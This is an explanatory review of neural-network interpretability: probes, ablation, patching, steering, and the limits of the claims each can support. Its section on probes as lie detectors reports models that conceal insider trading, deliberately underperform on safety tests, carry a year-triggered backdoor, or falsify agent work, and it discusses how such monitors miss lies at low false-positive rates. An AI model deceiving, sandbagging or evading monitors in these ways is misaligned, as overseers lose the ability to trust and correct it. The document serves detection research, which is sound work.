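# What interpretability methods can and cannot explain about neural networks

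## What can be read from a trained network, and what kinds of claim follow

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its developers choose the layout of the chain and the training procedure. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the constants, billions of them in a large language model, until the outputs fit the training data. Nobody writes the rules the finished network follows, so interpretability researchers try to work them out afterwards, by recording the numbers the network computes or by changing some of those numbers and watching the output.

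Interpretability research is about as old as modern neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it from the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that small networks learn concepts spread over many units, through the image classifiers of the 2010s, whose early layers respond to edges and later layers to more complex patterns, to language models. The aims of the research have changed over that time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes work on models simple enough to read from the start, such as small decision trees, work on why a complex model made a particular decision, and work on how a model solves a whole class of problems. The last is called mechanistic interpretability, and it usually studies transformers, the architecture behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

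### The parts of a language model

Suppose a transformer has to predict what comes after the text "The capital of France is". Software first splits the text into five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table of learned numbers supplies a vector for each token, usually hundreds or thousands of numbers long. The entries in this table are weights, which are fixed after training and stay the same for every prompt. The numbers the model computes while processing a prompt are called activations, and they vary with the prompt.

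Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the vector from the table. The model then passes the streams through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the position of "is", a head multiplies the stream by one block of weights to get a query, and multiplies the streams at all five positions by another block to get keys. The more closely a position's key matches the query, the larger the share that position contributes, and the shares add up to one. If "France" has a share of 0.8, the head's output at "is" consists mostly of information from the "France" position, transformed by two further blocks of weights.

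The other component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a weight matrix to produce a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function to each number (often one that replaces negative values with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron.

Heads and MLPs both add their outputs to the stream and erase nothing. If h₀ is the starting vector at some position, and a and m are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in each layer, then after L layers the stream is

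h_L = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L.

Barez and colleagues cite this sum, which ignores a rescaling step, as a main reason transformers suit mechanistic analysis, because researchers can ask what each term contributed. But each component takes the sum so far as its input, so the terms are not independent. A last matrix turns the final stream at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Paris" gets the highest score.

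The architecture permits many explanations of how the network produces "Paris", including the natural guess that some attention head carries information from "France" to the last position and some MLP turns it into "Paris".

### Why every number is not yet an explanation

Interpretability researchers have better access to their subject than most scientists do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that measurements of a network are exact, that experiments on it can be repeated perfectly, and that an experimenter can change any number in it at any moment. They compare this to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe. They use three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr to explain what is still missing. The implementation level covers the physical or arithmetical operations,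 which here are matrix multiplications. The algorithmic level covers the steps and representations those operations carry out, and the computational level covers what the procedure achieves and why it suits the task. We know practically everything about a neural network at the implementation level, but a question such as "how does it get from France to Paris?" belongs to the algorithmic level.

Working out a network's algorithm from its parts is difficult partly because the parts an engineer would name do not have one job each. A single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads. The algorithm may also be one that nobody would think of. They cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. To add 9 and 5 on a clock, a person takes 12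 from 14 and gets 2. The network had instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and researchers recognised it only in retrospect.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore tie understanding to compression. They say a good explanation is much shorter than the record of what happened and lets people predict further cases. They add that shortness alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't help anyone understand it.

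In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) disagree, arguing that neural networks are already explainable by the ordinary standards of the philosophy of science. In one classic form, an explanation derives an event from laws and particular facts. Replacing one of the laws with twenty smaller laws that jointly entail it makes the derivation harder to follow but no less valid. By that standard, a complete trace of the multiplications leading to the output "Paris" explains that output. In their view, complexity only prevents people from understanding the explanation, and they reserve the word "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that people can understand better.

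This disagreement is partly about a word, since both sides agree that reading the trace doesn't help anyone understand the network. But the account of Erasmus and colleagues is useful because it shows the need for a check. If interpretation replaces an exact account with an easier one, someone has to check that the easier one is still true of the network.

### The main families of method

Input attribution scores the parts of an input by their influence on the output. It might show that "France" influenced the output "Paris" more than "The" did. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations, such as whether the prompt mentions a European country.

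Interventions change an activation during a run. Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with an average. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different input, such as "The capital of Italy is". Steering adds a direction (a vector in activation space) to push the network's behaviour one way.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call those directions features and hope that each stands for one thing. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who identified it, carries out one behaviour. Some newer methods translate activations into ordinary sentences, usually with a language model.

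### Three rungs of causal question

These methods produce evidence of different strength. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions onto a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung, association, is about whether A and B occur together. The second, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, is about whether B would have been different in a case that has already happened if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself answer a question on a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to interpretability and work through the example of a chat model that refuses harmful requests.

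The first kind of claim is association. Researchers collect prompts, note for each whether the model refuses (y = 1) or complies (y = 0), and record the activations h at some layer. They then test whether knowing h improves the prediction of y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier layer might register something else, such as violent vocabulary, that affects both h and the decision to refuse.

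To reach the second rung, the experimenter sets h to a chosen value h′, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with the ordinary rate p(y). The "do" means that the value was imposed. A clear difference shows that intervening on h changes refusal under the test conditions. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network may have the same effect, or that the result will hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals).

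The counterfactual question is about a single run. If a prompt x₀ has jailbroken the model into answering a harmful request, the question is what change to the activations on that run would have made the model refuse. An answer supports a claim about that run only.

Joshi and colleagues hold that counterfactual claims need more than a patching experiment. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the counterfactual question is what it would have produced if layer 5 had held the activations it holds for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method answers such questions in three steps: infer the background factors that explain the observed run, impose the new value, and compute the result with those factors held fixed. Patching performs the second step, but the first and third require a structural causal model, which specifies the variables and how each depends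 on the others.

This requirement is easy to overstate. Apart from any random choice of the output token, a network is a deterministic function, so an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with the layer 5 vector swapped and see whether "Rome" comes out. This directly tests the effect of swapping the vector. Drawing a conclusion about a concept is harder, because the swapped vector carries everything that differs between the two prompts at that layer. Joshi and colleagues also observe that a result can reflect where the patch came from or how strongly the experimenter applied it. So "Rome" does not show that the model would have answered differently if only its representation of *location* had been different, which is usually what people want to know.

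They also borrow the statistical term "estimand" to help distinguish the questions. An estimand is the quantity that would answer a question if one could compute it exactly, and an estimator is a procedure that approximates that quantity from data. For refusal, the associational estimand is the dependence of y on h across ordinary prompts, and one way to gauge it is to measure a probe's accuracy on fresh examples. The interventional estimand is the difference in refusal rate between altered and unaltered runs over a stated population of prompts, which can be estimated by the average difference on a few hundred test prompts. The counterfactual estimand is the single output that prompt x₀ would have produced. A probe with 99 per cent accuracy is strong evidence about the associational estimand but no evidence about the interventional one. Even with the right estimand, the evidence may fit several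 rival explanations equally well, which is the problem of identifiability.

Published work often blurs the distinctions between these kinds of claim. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They treated verbs such as "encodes" and "computes", and phrases such as "the circuit", as claims on the top rung. Between 47 and 54 per cent of the claims were worded more strongly than their evidence supported, depending on how one treats phrases that may be only convention. The figure is rough, because language models did most of the classifying and agreed only moderately on a claim's rung (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The team also warns against citing it as a sign that the findings are unreliable. It measures what a reader could take from the wording, and a researcher who writes that a network "encodes" something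 may mean only that it can be decoded from the network.

### Explanation, prediction and control

A probe that forecasts refusals gives prediction, and a steering vector that produces them gives control. An explanation would have to describe the steps by which the model gets from a request to a refusal. Researchers often have one of these without the others. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe reads a concept accurately but steering along the same direction fails to change behaviour reliably. Barez and colleagues similarly note that researchers may find a mechanism and confirm its causal role but still be unable to control the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate when one is disabled. Control is also possible without much explanation. A single direction in the residual stream can steer a model towards or away from refusing, but Barez and colleagues caution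 that refusal may involve other, undiscovered structures across several layers.

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it matches what the network computes. It can be plausible without being faithful. For the clock-face network, "It adds the numbers and takes off twelve" is plausible and gives the right output every time, but the network does not compute its answer that way.

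Matching outputs is therefore a weak test of an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it behavioural faithfulness and contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate values to closely match the network's activations at each layer. Taking off twelve is not faithful in this second sense. The definition still leaves much to the researcher's judgement. An intermediate value such as "the country is France" is not a vector, so the researcher has to decide which activations represent it before measuring a match.

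### Two views of what an explanation is for

On the realist view, a network runs some algorithm, and an explanation succeeds to the extent that it recovers that algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this view, arguing that a network which generalises has learned real structure from its training data, and that its internal computations amount to an implicit explanation of its behaviour that researchers can extract. Without such a target, they think, nothing would separate a true explanation from a made-up one that happens to fit the outputs. Leo Gao, whom Barez and colleagues also class as a realist, advocates complete causal understanding of a model's computation even where it takes substantial resources.

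Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the realist programme but acknowledge that it depends on a conjecture. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. If it is false, they say, the project is intractable. They also allow that some behaviour may come from memorised answers or collections of faulty heuristics. So the realist programme might succeed for modular addition but fail for, say, refusal.

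On the pragmatic view, explanations should be judged by what people can do with them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and colleagues set out this view for interpretability in December 2025. They recommend choosing proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards some ultimate goal, and judging methods by their results on those tasks. They recommend this partly because they were disappointed with internal scores, such as how closely a sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations, which can be excellent while revealing little about what the model has learned. Sharkey and colleagues adopt a similarly practical definition of understanding, in which people understand a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals.

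Joshi and colleagues object that the pragmatist cannot avoid the question of what is really inside the network. They argue that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, which it will do only if the test has ruled out internal arrangements that would pass the proxy and fail later. Their example is probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which did well on data like their training data but failed when the data shifted. The objection is sound, but a pragmatist can accept it without becoming a realist, because the remedy is harder and more varied tests.

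Joshi and colleagues take a position between the two. They say researchers can establish structure that stays the same under every experiment they are able to run, without claiming to have found the model's "true" variables. If someone reports a "deception feature", a realist asks whether the network contains a component that does this job, while a pragmatist asks whether acting on the feature reliably reduces deception. Joshi and colleagues remark that much of the literature makes the realist claim but demonstrates only the pragmatist one.

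### What a claim has to specify

Whichever view one takes, a sentence like "this direction controls refusal" is too loose to test until it answers four questions.

- **About which part?** The direction may come from one layer or from all of them, and from the last token or from every token.
- **About which behaviour?** Refusal could mean that the reply opens with an apology, or that it withholds the harmful content. A model can do either without the other.
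- **Over which inputs?** A result on blunt requests in English may not hold for jailbreaks or for other languages.
- **Compared with what?** The comparison might be the unaltered model, a random direction of the same length, the same method applied to an untrained network, or simply a written instruction to refuse.

With the answers filled in, the claim might be that adding this direction at layer 12 raised the share of replies that withheld harmful content on 200 blunt requests in English, and raised it more than adding a random direction of the same length did.

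## Claims that information is present inside a network

Researchers usually support the claim that a network contains some piece of information by training a probe to predict it from the network's activations. A property Z is decodable from activations h if a probe of a stated kind, trained on one set of inputs, predicts Z from h on held-out inputs better than stated baselines do. Changing the kind of probe or the baselines can change whether Z counts as decodable, so a claim of decodability is incomplete unless it specifies both.

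### How a probe works

The simplest probe is linear. It computes

p(Z = k | h) = softmax(Ah + b)ₖ,

where A has one row of weights for each possible value k of Z, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a yes-or-no property this reduces to p(Z = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

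To train the probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records h each time, and adjusts A and b until the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new inputs and compares its accuracy with baselines. If 86 per cent of the words in a text are not names, a probe can reach 86 per cent accuracy by always answering "not a name". Other baselines include a probe given only the words and a probe on an untrained network.

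For yes-or-no properties, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUROC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative cases above positive ones.

### Finding a property or working it out

A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, with the activations supplying only raw material. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time, and then set the same kinds of probe a control task. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept it the same in every sentence, so that "dog"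 might always be an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe's high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

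Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early positions, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The original probes scored higher than the controls by 0.28 AUROC on average in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.26 in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B.

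Selectivity can show that a probe has memorised its answers, but it may not show that the probe calculates Z itself. Suppose one entry of h is +1 if the subject of a sentence is singular and −1 if it is plural, another entry does the same for the verb, and Z is whether the two agree. No linear probe can get all four combinations right. A probe with two hidden neurons can, by taking the absolute value of the entries' sum, which is 2 if they agree and 0 if they don't. It would score 100 per cent even if the network never compared the subject with the verb.

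Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that, under a mild assumption, a perfect probe would find exactly as much grammatical information in a network's activations as in the sentence itself, whatever the network had learned. Let Z be the grammatical property being probed, S a sentence and R the activations it produces. The mutual information I(Z; S) measures how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about Z. Processing a sentence cannot add information, so I(Z; R) ≤ I(Z; S). The assumption is that different sentences always produce different activations. One could then in principle recover S from R, so I(Z; R) ≥ I(Z; S), and the two quantities are equal.

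Pimentel and colleagues concluded that anyone who wants to measure information should use the most accurate probe available. They also objected that control tasks penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. But they conceded that many researchers want to know how *easily* a property can be extracted, and that nobody had defined this well. One later proposal, in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), is to measure how much information a probe can extract from a limited amount of data.

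The choice of probe makes a large difference. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) reports an experiment on networks that model atoms and molecules. The researchers subtracted from the activations everything that a linear method could predict from chemical composition, then probed for average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. A linear probe explained none of the variation in mass. Gradient-boosted trees, a much more flexible method, explained 68 to 95 per cent of it, because they could recover the mass from the nonlinear traces of composition that remained.

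The claim that a network contains Z is best read as a claim that a probe of a given simplicity can extract Z from it, given a certain amount of data. The preference for linear probes is a convention about what counts as easy to extract. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) suggests a more principled rule, that a family of probes should give the same result when the same computation appears in different internal coordinates.

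### From "a probe reads it" to "the model uses it"

Researchers often want to go further and say that the model uses Z. Written out, the argument is:

1. A probe predicts Z from h on held-out inputs and beats the baselines.
2. If so, h carries information about Z, and not only about something that tends to accompany Z.
3. If h carries information about Z, the rest of the network relies on it.
4. So the model uses Z to produce its output.

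Good controls can support premise 2, though they never rule out every correlate. Premise 3 is false because networks often carry useless information, even though training would seem to have no reason to put it there.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that probes can detect information a network did not need for its task. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes on one such network still distinguished past from present 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network of the same design trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks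 started with. With random starting vectors, the figures fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, which were still almost equal and well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

They also built an artificial task of deciding whether two strings begin with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings, where it did not affect the answer. Probes still detected whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance.

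To test premise 3 directly, one can remove the information and see whether performance suffers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which Google had trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for Z and erased its direction w from the activations. For a yes-or-no property this means replacing h with

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

They trained a new probe on what was left, erased that direction too, and continued until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the remaining activations. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. With nothing erased, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of the words correctly. The table gives percentages.

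| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after erasing the property | Word prediction after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

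Probes read fine-grained part of speech and the start of a phrase about equally well, but erasing part of speech ruined word prediction, while erasing phrase starts did no harm. The random control shows that a good part of that damage comes from erasing hundreds of directions of any kind.

The phrase results do not rule out that BERT uses phrase boundaries. BERT could see the words in this test. When Elazar and colleagues hid them, so that BERT had to guess from context, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while the random control lowered it to 57.3. BERT may also use the boundaries in earlier layers, and linear erasure can leave nonlinear traces, as it did with atomic mass.

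The same gap appears in newer models. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) found a direction in a Qwen model that clearly separated addition from subtraction in prompts such as (a ± b) × c, but adding that direction did not make the model switch operations.

### Probes as lie detectors

Much recent work on probes is about deception and follows the approach of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They gave a model the same factual statement under two instructions, to pretend to be honest or to pretend to be deceptive, and trained a linear probe to tell which instruction the model had been given. The probe then reached an AUROC above 0.96 in much more elaborate settings, in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests.

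The recipe did less well on some datasets when Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied it to Google's Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Across ten datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. On deliberate underperformance it was only 0.518. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The ordinary probe also raised false alarms on fiction. In one scenario, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to put the company's reputation before candour, and the probe flagged its truthful answer about the 737 MAX. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to departures from what the role calls for rather than to falsehood.

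A larger test, Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), contains 72,863 lies and honest replies generated by four open-weight models. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it is under no pressure. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested a linear probe on a Mistral model, using four of the Liars' Bench datasets. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 when the model tried to convince a user of something false about itself, 0.56 when it hid that it knew the user's gender, 0.31 when it picked wrong answers to hazardous questions, and 0.13 when it denied knowing the answers to such questions. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset, which read the activations after a follow-up question about deception, scored from 0.82 to 1.00.

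So in every dataset something in the activations separated the lies from the honest replies, but the general probe used the wrong direction. The difference need not be dishonesty. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found that, for denials of knowledge by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, checking only whether a reply claims ignorance separates lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations. This works because nearly all the lies claim ignorance and most of the honest answers don't.

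They therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." They built a direction from the difference between activations on questions the model could answer and on questions nobody could, with the same scripted denial after each. This direction scored 0.793, while only one random direction in forty scored above 0.733. The result held on Mistral's model and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. This is better evidence that a probe can detect something about what a model knows, but the lies and the honest denials still answered different questions, so the topic may explain part of the result.

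A probe can also have a good AUROC and be useless as an alarm. One of Al Zami and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.936 on Llama's denials of knowledge, but at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of replies to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies. Most of the lies scored higher than the honest answers in the same dataset, but all of them scored below the threshold. When the team reset the threshold for each dataset to flag 1 per cent of its honest answers, the best of six detectors caught 47 per cent of the lies.

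*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a similar drop for AI agents that falsify their work. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive runs when the false-positive rate on neutral turns was 2 per cent, and 18.9 per cent when that rate was 1 per cent. The probe read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts from another, Google's Gemini. The probe could therefore detect only what was visible in the transcripts, not anything hidden in Gemini's activations.

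The labels may also be wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) argues that models trained to lie for such tests may not hold the beliefs they supposedly deny, and reports wrong labels in the setting with hazardous questions. If the model has no contrary belief, a probe that detects no lie is right, but the test counts the result as a miss.

### What an alarm has to show

Defenders of probes reply that a monitor needs to predict deception, not explain it. Barez and colleagues hold that probes alone give no mechanistic understanding, but they accept this argument for detection. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who studied a model trained to behave normally when the prompt indicated the year 2023 and harmfully when it indicated 2024. A direction built from "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" identified the harmful cases with an AUROC above 0.99, although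 the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

The reply is sound. An alarm can use anything that reliably accompanies lying, whether or not the model uses it. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues' case was an easy one. They thought the two kinds of activation were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. In harder cases, the defender has to show that the correlation holds in the conditions where the alarm will run. That means testing on kinds of lie absent from training, reporting results for each kind separately, and setting the threshold beforehand on ordinary traffic.

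The false-positive rate also has to be lower when lies are rarer. Suppose a model gives a million replies a day and 1,000 of them are lies. An alarm that catches 47 per cent of lies with 1 per cent false positives would flag 470 lies and 9,990 honest replies, so fewer than one in twenty flagged replies would be lies. It would also miss 530 lies, so the lack of an alarm would be weak evidence that a particular reply was honest. Such an alarm may still be useful for choosing which replies to examine more closely, one of the uses Barez and colleagues recommend.

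Finally, a probe should find something that a reader of the transcript could not. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the strongest detector overall on Liars' Bench was a language model that read the conversation. But it could not detect false denials of knowledge, because whether "I do not know" is a lie depends on what the model being tested knows. A probe would be most valuable for detecting these lies, so its detection rate on them matters more than its average over a benchmark.

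## Claims that an internal part causes a behaviour

A probe cannot show whether a network uses the information the probe finds. To test whether a neuron, attention head, layer or direction affects the output, researchers intervene on it by ablation, activation patching or steering.

### Ablation, patching and steering

The procedure is much the same for all three methods. The researcher records a score s(x), such as the probability of "Paris", on an ordinary run of prompt x, and again after replacing the activation h of the chosen part with another value h̃. The effect is the average difference over many prompts:

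effect = average over x of [s(x | do(h := h̃)) − s(x)].

The methods differ in h̃, the value that replaces h. Ablation uses zero, the average of h over many prompts, or its value on an unrelated prompt. The effect shows how much the score depends on what the part normally adds. Activation patching uses h(x′), the value from a chosen second prompt x′. The effect shows how far this part alone can move the answer towards the one for x′. Steering uses h + λv, where v is a direction and λ sets the strength. The effect shows how the score responds to a push of that size.

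### Necessary, sufficient and contributing

A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour fail. It is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour while the other candidate parts are switched off. It contributes if altering it changes the measured behaviour in at least some circumstances. All three depend on the prompts tested.

Suppose a network has two relevant parts, A and B. In an ordinary run, both are active and the score for the right answer is 10. The table gives the score under three possible rules for combining A and B.

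| Rule | A and B active | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part suffices | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Both parts are needed | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contributions add up | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Under the first rule, ablating either part alone doesn't change the score, because the other still produces all of it. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. But ablating both lowers the score from 10 to 0, and restoring A alone brings it back to 10. Under the second rule, ablating either part lowers the score from 10 to 0, and if both have been ablated, restoring only one leaves it at 0.

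Ablating pairs would expose the redundancy, but a network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and a backup may involve more than two parts.

### Self-repair

In real networks, a backup may be inactive until another part fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer (a logit is a token's score before conversion to a probability). The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers react.

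In most layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output. After attention layer 18 was ablated, for example, attention layer 20 added much more to the top answer's logit than it had before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. These reactions were strongest when a middle layer was ablated, and they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. If such a layer normally added 10 to the logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 3.

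An earlier proposed explanation was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. That cannot be the reason here, because this model was trained without dropout. The experiment does not show whether layer 20 supplied the missing information or only made up for its effect on the final answer.

Layers also counteract each other in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open-weight models, neighbouring layers tended to add vectors pointing in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means opposite directions and 1 means the same direction). When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction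 changed roughly in proportion.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs very large additions, since the next layer may remove part of what a researcher adds. It probably isn't the whole explanation of self-repair, because they did not find the pattern in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, while McGrath and colleagues cite earlier work that found backup heads in GPT-2's smallest version.

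### Choosing the replacement and the score

Suppose a part adds 5 to the score on prompts about cities and 4 on all others. On a city prompt, replacing its output with zero lowers the score by 5. Replacing it with the average over an equal mix of city and other prompts lowers the score by 0.5, and patching in its output from a non-city prompt lowers it by 1. The drop from zero ablation includes the 4 points that the part adds regardless of topic. Values taken from single prompts can also be erratic, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over replacements from 15 prompts.

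The replacement may also be a value the part never produces. If a neuron always outputs +1 or −1, both its average and zero can be values that later layers never normally receive. Any damage may then come from the unusual input and be poor evidence of what the neuron normally does. Patching avoids this for a whole part, since h(x′) is a real activation, but combining it with activations from x may still give a combination that no prompt would produce.

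The choice of score matters just as much, because the same ablation can appear to have a small effect, a large one or none. For example, an ablation might lower the probability of "Paris" from 0.99 to 0.90, a drop of 9 percentage points. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), would fall by about half, from 4.6 to 2.2. The model's first choice would still be "Paris".

### The subspace illusion

Patching a single direction is more precise than patching a whole layer, but it can mislead in a way that patching the whole layer does not. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how.

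Suppose a part's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on both prompts, although later layers would respond if it changed. The activations are therefore h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0), and the network distinguishes the prompts by some other route. Copying the whole activation from A into the run on B has no effect on the output, because only the unused number changes.

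Now patch only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The rule is to change h_B along v until it lies as far along v as h_A does:

h̃ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v = (−1, 0) + √2 v = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, so the output changes. The patch has taken a difference in a number that no later layer uses and copied it into one that later layers do use. The network never used this part to distinguish A from B, and it never produces (0, 1) by itself, but a researcher who saw the output change might conclude that it stores the distinction along the diagonal.

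Makelov and colleagues found this in the smallest GPT-2 model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. They used an optimisation method, distributed alignment search, to find the direction that, when patched, best made the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

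| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by optimisation | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

The disconnected part is whatever has no effect on the next step. For the MLP, this follows from the weights. The second matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. For the residual stream, the researchers counted a part as disconnected if it had no effect on three attention heads known to matter for this task. The residual stream direction passed both checks, and the MLP direction failed both. After replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, the researchers could still find a direction there with an even stronger effect on the output.

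In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" and argue that the test would also reject good explanations. Their example is a small network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third number plainly carries the signal. The test removes the disconnected part of that number's direction, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this remainder from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8, whereas patching the third number gives 5.

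But this result depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the direction it spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. The three numbers then become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the third number passes. Rescaling therefore removes the shortfall, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the shortfall worse.

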